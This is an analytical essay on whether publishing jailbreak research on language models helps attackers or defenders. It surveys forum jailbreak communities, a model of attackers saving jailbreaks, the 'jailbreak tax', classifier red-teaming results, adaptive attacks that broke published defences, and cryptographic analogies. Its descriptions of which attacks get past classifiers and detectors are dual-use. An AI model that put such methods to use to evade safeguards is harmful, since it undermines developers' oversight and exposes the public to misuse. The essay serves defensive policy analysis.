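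Safeguards have improved since then, but the communities are still active. *Blind Compliance* describes one forum for jailbreaking Claude with 37,000 weekly visitors and 148 weekly contributions, or 250 visitors for every contribution. Most visitors evidently come to read or copy. Nobody knows how many want help with something dangerous. The post advertising one popular prompt showed Claude Opus 4.6 producing malware and weapons instructions as well as pornography, so the same prompt serves users with very different aims.

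Malicious users find it easier to copy a ready-made prompt from a forum than to work from an academic paper, so a paper describing a technique already circulating on forums helps few additional attackers. A paper describing a technique new to the forums could help many more, because a hobbyist can turn it into a prompt and post it there.

### What attackers would have had anyway

It is hard to tell whether publication spread a technique, even when attackers have clearly adopted it. In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers had Claude carry out much of the work autonomously. By September 2026, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated was working in a similar way. The account may have given them the idea, but they could also have got it from freely available software for running AI agents, such as PentAGI, which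 reproduces much of the method, or worked it out themselves as models improved.

The same problem arises with public jailbreaking techniques. Either Barton-Cooper or Gleave combined such techniques into universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models. A patient attacker could probably do the same, so another paper about a simple technique adds little to what attackers can already get. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of argument, because everyone who published one of these techniques could have made it. Combining public techniques also didn't produce universal jailbreaks for the other two models, so a publication that broke those could give attackers something they would struggle to assemble themselves.

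#### Open-weight models as substitutes

Attackers can also download an open-weight model instead of jailbreaking a hosted one. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reports that NBC News got explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries from OpenAI's two open-weight models, while the hosted GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests. GPT-5-mini, a smaller hosted model that ChatGPT sometimes used when people reached their usage limits, failed to refuse 49% of the time.

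How well an open-weight model substitutes for a jailbroken closed one depends on the gap in ability between them. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, puts open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Removing their safeguards has also become much easier and more popular, according to WBUR's version of the same story. An attacker who wants to write a convincing scam email loses little by using an open-weight model. In cybersecurity, a lag of even a few months can matter, because the best closed models are becoming good at writing code that exploits flaws, and defenders can use them to find and patch those flaws first.

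A jailbreak of a particular hosted model helps attackers less as open-weight models catch up with that model. After a year or so, publishing it may give attackers nothing they couldn't get by downloading an open-weight model. This is a reason to delay publication rather than rule it out, provided the technique doesn't also work on the developer's newer models.

Many attackers still go to considerable trouble to use hosted models, even though they could download open-weight models for free. Google's May 2026 report describes tools that automatically register and pool accounts so that attackers can keep using premium models after a ban. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*, which summarises Google's September report, adds that attackers buy stolen developer credentials to run AI at other companies' expense. Anthropic found an attacker who used a victim's stolen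 access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Some attackers may use hosted models more to save money than to get a better model, since the largest open-weight models need expensive computers to run.

#### Jailbreaks that attackers keep for later

Attackers may also have techniques that nobody has seen them use. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a skilled attacker has a reason to save a strong jailbreak. Using it makes the developer more likely to find and fix the weakness, and next year's model will be more useful to attack.

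The essay sets this out as a simple calculation. Let d be the number of months that the attacker waits and h the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of still working. Let t be the number of months in which the abilities of AI models double. The chance that the jailbreak still works after the wait is 2^(−d/h). If using it today is worth 1, using it later is worth 1 + d/t, provided it still works. The attacker chooses d to maximise the expected value:

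2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

The best delay is h ÷ ln 2 − t, which is about 1.44h − t, or zero if that is negative. For t, the essay uses 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI agents can complete. The formula then gives these results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value, compared with using it today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 1.0 times |
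| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

If such attackers exist, the jailbreaks that companies see today are not the strongest ones available, and a researcher who finds a new technique may not be the first to find it. If an attacker has been saving the same technique, reporting it would let the developer repair the weakness before the attacker used it. Regular reporting would also discourage attackers from saving jailbreaks. If it cut the typical half-life of a jailbreak from a year to three months, attackers would do best to use theirs almost immediately, on less capable models. Private reports have the same advantages as long as the developer acts on them, so these advantages are not a reason to publish rather than report privately.

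None of this is evidence that attackers are saving jailbreaks. The essay describes this as reasonably likely for some well-funded groups, by analogy with the stockpiles of software exploits that RAND studied. It also acknowledges that the value of misuse might level off, or grow faster than the formula assumes. The calculation treats using a jailbreak as a single event, but an attacker could use one sparingly for months before anyone noticed. A simpler explanation for the crude pretexts in Biasini's records is that those attackers didn't need anything better.

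### How well a jailbroken model works

A jailbreak can get a model to answer, but the answer can still be poor. In 2025 Kristina Nikolić and colleagues defined the "jailbreak tax" as the share of its usefulness that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. If the tax is high, publishing a jailbreak would do less harm than you would expect from its success rate.

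Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, summarise those earlier results and extend the measurement to newer models.

| | Nikolić and colleagues, 2025 | Zhu and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1, in sizes up to 405 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models: Opus 4.6 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4, and Haiku 4.5 |
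| Techniques | 8 | 28 |
| Tasks | Mathematics and biology questions | Five multiple-choice science tests, chosen for their bearing on biology |
| Loss of performance | From almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the technique | On average, from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort |

The two studies are compatible. Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax depends heavily on the technique, and Zhu and colleagues found that it also depends on the model. Elaborate jailbreaks give a model extra work before it can answer the question. Weaker models often fail at that work, while stronger ones can do it and still answer the question. At maximum effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

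For each jailbreak and test, Zhu and colleagues asked the questions in ten ways and kept the highest score, to try to match the best performance an attacker could get. They work for Anthropic, which has nothing to gain from making jailbreaks of its own models look more dangerous. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

But these tests leave out much of what attackers do. All the questions were harmless, so Zhu and colleagues had to assume that a model would perform similarly on dangerous ones. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12% on the least. In a preliminary experiment, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40% when a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked as an agent on a biology task. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2026 *GTIG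 AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompts to teams of AI agents. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce performance most on the kind of work that attackers increasingly want from AI.

The loss in performance from a jailbreak is probably smallest for the pretexts that Google and Cisco Talos observed. Performance generally fell further as a jailbreak added more text to the request, and these pretexts are short false claims of permission that add very little. Attackers who use them may therefore get almost the full ability of the model.

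A jailbreak that preserves a model's abilities is useful only if it also gets past the classifiers, and most of the 28 did not. Zhu and colleagues tested them with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with its strongest classifiers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's attack, got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced performance by less than 5%. The next best jailbreak got past it 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced performance by 10% to 14%. Some of the most elaborate jailbreaks also succeeded often, but they reduced performance by about a third.

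Publishing one of the many jailbreaks that classifiers already stop gives attackers little against these models. But if full instructions for the UK institute's attack were published before developers had a defence, they could give skilled attackers access to nearly all of the model's capabilities. This supports the institute's decision to withhold significant details.

### The attacker's own skill

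Attackers may not be able to make good use of even a fully capable model. Biasini found that skill largely determined what attackers achieved. Experienced attackers built complex tools, while novices assembled malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. If this holds generally, a published jailbreak mainly helps people who already know what to ask for and can recognise a wrong answer.

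Anthropic's records suggest that attackers' technical skill matters less than it used to. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute to the harm, and the likely impact. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

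Biasini judged the tools that attackers ended up with, while much of Anthropic's score reflects what attackers asked Claude to do. An unskilled user can ask for help inside a victim's network and still fail to use it well. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They sorted the accounts by type of cyberattack, so their figures can't show how much of the increase came from jailbreaks, published or not.

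Some of the cases in Anthropic's September report do point to large gains. One Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. A criminal operation used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers like these could make good use of a jailbreak for a stronger model.

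### AI systems that read about attacks

Attackers increasingly give what defenders have published to AI systems, though discussions of publication usually assume a human reader. Google's May 2026 report describes attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains examples of more than 85,000 real software flaws, which a Chinese bug-reporting site collected between 2010 and 2016. The examples help the model examine new code as an experienced researcher would. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether published exploits worked. Anthropic found a criminal who appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions for information about specific targets.

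These examples concern software flaws, and they don't show that criminals are feeding jailbreak papers to AI systems. But the method would carry over easily to jailbreak papers. It also lets attackers use more of what has been published. Few people would read 85,000 old reports to find the handful that help with a particular target, but an AI system can search them all. A technique that seemed too obscure or minor to matter when it was published may become useful years later.

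AI systems can also find jailbreaks themselves. In a September 2026 CyberScoop interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, the guest described training AI attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many approaches and learns from those that succeed. He also described researchers finding jailbreaks on small open-weight models that then worked directly on the most advanced models. If attackers can generate techniques this way, they depend less on publications, and any single paper does less harm. A paper could still save them time by showing which kind of attack to look for.

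A jailbreak paper may help attackers even if it leaves out the code. Omitting the code mainly stops people who couldn't write their own, and AI coding tools can now write much of it from a description. In 2024, GPT-4 agents could exploit most of the known software flaws they were tested on when given the published descriptions, and today's models write code far better. Hosted models may refuse to build a jailbreak, but an attacker can use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

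When researchers withhold code, an attacker still has to spend some time and money rebuilding it, and an AI system may fail to reconstruct a step that the paper leaves out. Anthropic's staff built their own version of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, but they had a working partnership with the UK institute and may have known more than its paper revealed. Their version therefore doesn't prove that an incomplete paper is enough, and an outsider could find the attack much harder to rebuild.

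Defenders also benefit from AI that can do much of the work of rebuilding an attack. A paper without code is more useful to them than it was a few years ago, so withholding code hinders defence less. Zhu and colleagues left the full text of their 28 jailbreaks out of their paper to avoid helping attackers, but they included a short description of each. A capable coding model could probably work from the simplest of those descriptions.

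## Do defenders learn from published jailbreaks?

Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers somewhat, but it may be worthwhile if developers learn enough from it to build stronger safeguards. Safeguards on some leading models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, while researchers were publishing many jailbreaks, but it is hard to tell whether the publications caused the improvement.

### The time it takes to find a jailbreak

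The strongest evidence of improvement comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it gets forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. An expert seeking help with biological misuse needed ten minutes to jailbreak one leading model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

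The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this 40-fold increase as progress "between model generations", but the institute didn't name the two models or say whether the same company made both. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others'. If different companies made the two models in the report, a good part of the increase could reflect that difference.

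The ten-minute figure also depends on what other people had published. The expert broke the older model with a technique that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the newer model. Without the public technique, the older model would presumably have taken longer to break, so the comparison reflects the availability of public attacks as well as the strength of the safeguards. On the other hand, Davies, who called time a "pretty rough metric", said that his team's methods had become more sophisticated over two years of testing, so the same number of hours may now represent a stronger safeguard.

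Safeguards also vary in strength by subject. The team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

Newer results suggest that safeguards against cyberattacks have improved too. In 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

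Other companies are well behind. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four leading models in July 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and recombined them. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

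| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Gleave co-wrote the paper, so this is probably the test behind the results on combined techniques that he and Barton-Cooper reported. To save money, the team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are often the most effective against strong safeguards. The two clean results therefore show that the best safeguards now resist fixed combinations of known techniques. They are little evidence of how those safeguards would hold up against a skilled attacker who keeps adapting, as the UK institute's experts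 do.

### Publication, private testing and investment

The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress on biological misuse to several changes. OpenAI began training models to reason about its safety rules before answering, Anthropic added new classifiers, and companies put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Published attacks may have contributed to all of these changes, but so may private tests by the institute, paid contractors and the companies' own staff.

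Publication can't be the whole explanation, because every company can read the same papers, yet the cost of jailbreaking a leading model varies more than a hundredfold. One model took hours to jailbreak on biology but only minutes on other subjects, even though many published techniques work on any subject. Timm and colleagues found a similar pattern in successive versions of Grok. Their expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four subjects. Its developer, SpaceXAI, evidently worked on biology in particular.

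Davies thinks the gains came mainly from companies' effort and investment, not from models getting smarter. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, which supports his second point.

But companies have to invest in something specific, and a well-funded safeguards team will probably start by collecting every known attack. Private testers also learn much of their craft from public work. The expert who broke the older model in ten minutes used a technique someone else had published. If that expert reported it to the developer, as the institute usually does, it is hard to say whether the developer learned from publication or from private testing.

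Researchers can't tell from the available data whether defenders learn from published jailbreaks. There is no comparison group of companies that built safeguards without access to published jailbreaks, and companies made many changes at once. To separate the causes, researchers would need internal records showing which report, paper or test led to each new set of training examples and each design change, and companies don't normally release these.

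### How Anthropic built and tested its classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a partial record of how one safeguard drew on known jailbreaks. The safeguard is a set of classifiers trained from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not get from the model. Claude used the list to write large numbers of sample requests and answers. Anthropic then varied these samples, partly by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so other people's attacks helped shape the training data. To test the classifiers, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, many modelled on the most effective attacks of the time. These prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

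Anthropic also invited people to attack a prototype of the system. In a two-month contest, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, with up to $15,000 on offer for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

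In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days. By the end, 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four had got detailed answers to all eight. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

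Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader immediately told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first success. The public could take part, but Anthropic asked people to report their findings under its disclosure policy. The demonstration is therefore good evidence for inviting many outsiders to attack a safeguard, but much weaker evidence for publishing successful attacks.

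In later testing, some attacks succeeded because the design used one classifier to examine the user's request and another to examine the model's answer, and neither examined both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. It then reduced the computation needed by running a lightweight check on every conversation and the full classifier only on suspicious ones. In the final version, the lightweight check looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal calculations.

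Paid testers attacked each version. In the table, a weakness is serious if it let testers get detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and a jailbreak is universal if it let them get detailed answers to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
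| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap check followed by a full classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The final version needed far less computing power than the original and refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of more than 1,700 hours spent trying to break this version.

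The trend is less certain than it looks because testers found few weaknesses. If the final version had been no better than the original, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers would still have found one weakness or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. The zero in the third row applies only to the paid programme. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

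The final version's clean record did not last long either. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that later got past Anthropic's strongest classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

Most of the identifiable lessons in this history came from people Anthropic had invited or paid, though published jailbreaks provided some of the starting material. Anthropic then published both the flaw in its old design and the fix, so other developers could avoid the same mistake without first being attacked.

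Other developers may need such accounts of defences more than they need new attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its test, reports that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already use defences against each class. Google and SpaceXAI could therefore have prevented many of these jailbreaks with methods that were already public. Another paper on the same attacks would add little to the information already available to them.

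### Shared tests and tuning to known attacks

Published attacks also let outsiders test different companies' models in the same way. Developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which doesn't tell customers how it compares with a rival. FAR.AI's leaderboard makes that comparison, and it may embarrass the weaker companies into catching up. More such comparisons have followed, including an index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026). The index combines four public tests with a new test of whether common jailbreaking techniques overcome a model's refusals. It also gives models credit for answering harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything can't do well.

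A well-known drawback of shared tests is that developers can tune a safeguard to them. A model that refuses every published prompt may be responding to the wording rather than to the harmful request. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation, so they wrote new versions of public techniques for their test. The underlying techniques still worked on Grok and Gemini.

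A benchmark published in October 2026 shows signs of a subtler form of tuning. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then in the form of known jailbreaks. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19%. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. This is hard to explain if the models were responding only to what the user wanted, since the jailbreaks contained the same requests in disguise.

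Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. They also mention other possible causes, including errors by the automated graders and models failing to understand the disguised request. Researchers could test the first explanation by putting harmless requests in the same disguises and checking whether the models refuse those too.

A safeguard of that kind is useful against people who copy prompts from the internet, who are probably most of those who try. It fails against anyone who writes a jailbreak in an unfamiliar style, and it can refuse novelists or programmers whose harmless requests resemble a jailbreak. If few attacks succeed on a public test, the safeguard may have really improved, or it may only block attacks like those in the test. MLCommons keeps its prompts private partly for this reason, but a developer can still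 tune a model to the published techniques they are based on.

### Defences that only seemed to work

The clearest benefit of publishing attacks has been exposing weak defences. AI researchers were doing this well before ChatGPT. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Researchers called the altered images adversarial examples and began to propose defences, often reporting excellent results.

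Most of these defences failed once someone seriously tried to break them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year, Anish Athalye joined them to examine nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The usual attack uses the gradient, which measures how the classifier's answer changes as each part of the image changes. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless or misleading, often without their designers intending it, so the usual attack failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Using methods adapted to each defence, the three researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

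The exercise also helped to show what worked. In one defence that held up, the designers trained the classifier on new attacks, which they generated against its current version throughout training. This protected only against the kinds of change used in training, but it had survived strong attacks, and researchers could then concentrate on it.

Many defenders still did not properly test their defences against attacks designed to beat them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 more defences, although most of the designers had tried to follow the advice about adaptive testing. Researchers who turned to language models repeated the error on a larger scale, often testing a new defence on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks or on a standard attack that nobody had adapted to it.

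In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and broke all 12 fully or substantially. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they adapted an attack from an existing family, using automated search, AI systems trained to find attacks, or people. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

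The defences failed regardless of how they worked. Three relied on instructions added to the prompt. Two of these had stopped about 99% of the attacks in a fixed test, but adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Three others trained the model on known attacks, and attackers' success rate against one of them rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Four were separate detectors, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, and 71% of attacks got past even the most resistant of them. The last two relied on a check meant to be hidden from attackers.

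Attacks on MELON, one of those hidden-check defences, give a rough measure of how much secrecy helps. An automated attack that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge of the published design succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy would have helped somewhat, but not enough to make MELON safe to rely on, as a cryptographer would expect from Kerckhoffs's principle.

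People were still better attackers than automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants together succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A company that tests its safeguards only with automated attacks will therefore miss some weaknesses.

The study is a limited guide to deployed safeguards. Many of the 12 defences it tested were academic proposals, and some addressed only prompt injection. The attackers could use large amounts of computing power and sometimes saw a detector's confidence scores, which a company would normally hide. A company can also ban an account after repeated failed attacks. Even so, the study gives good evidence that these defences would not stop a determined attacker, which anyone planning to depend on one needed to know.

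The team acknowledged that others could misuse its attack methods but thought that keeping them private would be more dangerous, because people would keep deploying defences that only appeared to work. This argument is stronger than the usual one for publishing a jailbreak of a particular product because it doesn't depend on a quick repair, since customers can choose a different defence or add another. A private report to each of the 12 sets of designers would not have warned their customers or the researchers about to make the same mistake.

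There is less evidence that researchers act on such warnings. The same lesson had already been public for seven years when Nasr and colleagues judged the testing of language-model defences to be worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier. The 2026 tests by Timm's and Maple's teams also use fixed attacks, a limit both teams acknowledge.

### The case for fewer jailbreak papers

Javier Rando, the researcher who doubts that patches fix the underlying weakness, thinks most new jailbreak papers teach defenders very little. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, his essay for ICLR Blogposts, he compares the field to ImageNet, a contest in which research teams sought slightly better scores at labelling photographs. Many papers slightly change a known technique and report a success rate a few points higher. Defenders already know that role-play can fool models, for instance, so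 another fictional scenario adds almost nothing.

He asks researchers to consider whether they are about to find a new weakness or just a better way to exploit an old one. In his view, a paper is worth writing if it breaks a defence that people believe to be strong, or examines a new kind of system, such as AI agents or models that handle images as well as text. He notes that researchers still test defences with the attack that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, rather than its many slightly improved successors. If even specialists don't use the successors, developers probably gain little from them.

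*The Attacker Moves Second* would pass Rando's test, even though its techniques were not fundamentally new, because it broke defences whose developers had claimed they were robust. The results from Timm and colleagues also tend to support him. Their expert found far more universal jailbreaks than random search did, but in largely the same places. Across the two weaker models and five subjects, the success rates of the two methods were closely correlated (0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The expert's skill produced better attacks on weaknesses that random search had already revealed. This pattern comes from only two models and may not hold for stronger ones.

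Small variations do have one practical use, because developers need many examples of a technique to train a classifier. But the experiments on rapid repair showed that a language model can write those examples from a single one, so nobody needs to publish each variation as a paper.

Rando's essay includes several objections from his colleagues. One is that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work. Rando agrees, and suggests asking outside colleagues and reviewers before starting a project. This is sensible but slow, and reviewers also struggle to recognise which small result will matter later.

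Another objection was that incremental papers train people and build knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepted this, but thought newcomers could learn as much from more promising problems. The history of cryptography gives his critics some support, since academics built their skill partly through attacks that improved only slightly on earlier ones. But cryptographers can count the steps an attack on a cipher needs, so even a small improvement helps them measure the cipher's safety margin. Raising a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 85% gives no comparable measure of how close a safeguard is to failing, since the safeguard had already failed at 80%.

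The best-supported objection is that safeguards are getting better. Rando agreed that systems have become more robust in practice, but credited this mostly to companies placing models inside closed systems with many components. He warned that such systems are harder for outsiders to evaluate. When a jailbreak fails, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused, a classifier caught the attempt or the company had blocked that exact prompt. Other developers then learn much less from a paper reporting the failure than they would if they knew which component had stopped the attack.

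## Can a model safeguard be proved secure, as a cipher can?

If developers could prove in advance that a safeguard works, they would need far fewer attacks to test it, published or private. Cryptographers can prove less about their ciphers than many people assume, and even AES, the most widely used cipher, has no proof of its overall security. But they can state exactly what an attacker must be unable to do for a cipher to be secure, and nobody has yet done this for an AI model's safeguards.

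### Games and reductions

A security proof starts with a game between an attacker and a referee. In the usual game for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages of the same length. The referee picks a secret key, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result. The attacker wins by identifying which message was encrypted. Guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage, the amount by which the chance of winning exceeds one half. They consider a cipher secure in this sense if nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can get more than a negligible advantage.

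The attacker's advantage is exactly zero against one cipher, the one-time pad. It uses a random key as long as the message and compares the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Suppose the attacker offers the messages 0110 and 1011 and gets back 1100. The first message produces that result with the key 1010, and the second with the key 0111. The referee was equally likely to pick either key, so the attacker has learned nothing about the coin. The same is true of any two messages, however much computing power the attacker has.

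But the key must be as long as everything you want to send, and you can never reuse it. Many practical ciphers instead stretch a short key into a long stream of bits that looks random, and use the stream in place of the pad. Cryptographers prove security by a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack into a solution to a problem they believe is hard.

The hard problem here is telling the stretched bits from truly random ones. Suppose an attacker can win the encryption game 60% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether a supply of bits is stretched or truly random can act as the referee and use those bits as the key. The attacker wins 60% of the games if the bits are stretched, but only half if they are truly random, because the cipher is then a one-time pad. After enough games, the referee can tell which kind of bits they are. So if nobody can tell stretched bits from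 random ones, nobody can win the game 60% of the time.

Cryptographers can't yet prove, without assumptions, that any method of stretching short keys is secure. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open, by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

A proof can also remain correct after its assumption has lost support. In the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein discusses a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for ring-LWE, a problem used in lattice cryptography. The paper assumed that certain problems about ideal lattices, a highly structured kind, are hard. Bernstein argues that later attacks have weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now rely on them as a foundation. He has long criticized such systems, but Anthropic's quantum attack of November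 2026 also applies to some versions of ring-LWE. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers.

Public-key cryptography depends on only a handful of these hard problems. In *some notes about anthropics new results*, Matthew Green writes that too few people have studied even the older ones, such as the problem behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

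### AES and its safety margin

Nobody has shown that breaking AES would solve a simpler problem that mathematicians already believe to be hard.

AES's designers could prove that it resists the basic forms of two important attacks, differential and linear cryptanalysis. Differential cryptanalysis, which IBM kept secret in the 1970s, tracks how a change in a message spreads through the cipher. In each round, AES replaces every byte using a lookup table, the S-box. Any given change to the S-box's input produces a particular change in its output for at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs, a probability of 1/64. Over four rounds, any pattern of changes must alter the inputs of at least 25 S-boxes, so its estimated probability is at most (1/64)^25, or 2^-150. That is too small to exploit, because an AES block has only 2^128 possible values.

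A similar calculation covers linear cryptanalysis, which looks for statistical links between messages, their encrypted forms and the key. These proofs don't protect AES from other kinds of attack. The designers used an algebraic formula to make the S-box resistant to the attacks the proofs cover. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini describe how an AI model, working on its own, found a way to exploit that formula. Anthropic announced this attack, on a seven-round version of AES, alongside the attack on HAWK.

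Trust in the full AES cipher comes from decades of failed attacks. The best attack on all ten rounds hardly improves on trying every key. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) reduced the work from 2^128 steps to 2^126.1, about a quarter as much. Attacks on seven rounds have improved much more.

| Attack on AES with a 128-bit key | Rounds attacked, out of 10 | Approximate number of steps |
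|---|---|---|
| Seven-round attack of 2010 | 7 | 2^116 |
| Seven-round attack of 2013 | 7 | 2^99 |
| Nasr and Carlini's attack | 7 | 2^89 to 2^91 |
| Bogdanov and colleagues' attack | 10 | 2^126 |
| Trying every key | 10 | 2^128 |

Even the seven-round attack is far from practical. The attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. At a trillion messages per second, this would take about 1.3 trillion years.

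The cipher's security margin consists of the rounds that nobody can usefully attack. Between 2010 and 2026, researchers made the seven-round attack on AES-128 tens of millions of times faster, but cryptography conference slides by Sun, List and Zhang (2026) still list seven as the most rounds for which anyone has recovered a key by such methods. If someone reached eight or nine rounds, users would probably have years to prepare a replacement.

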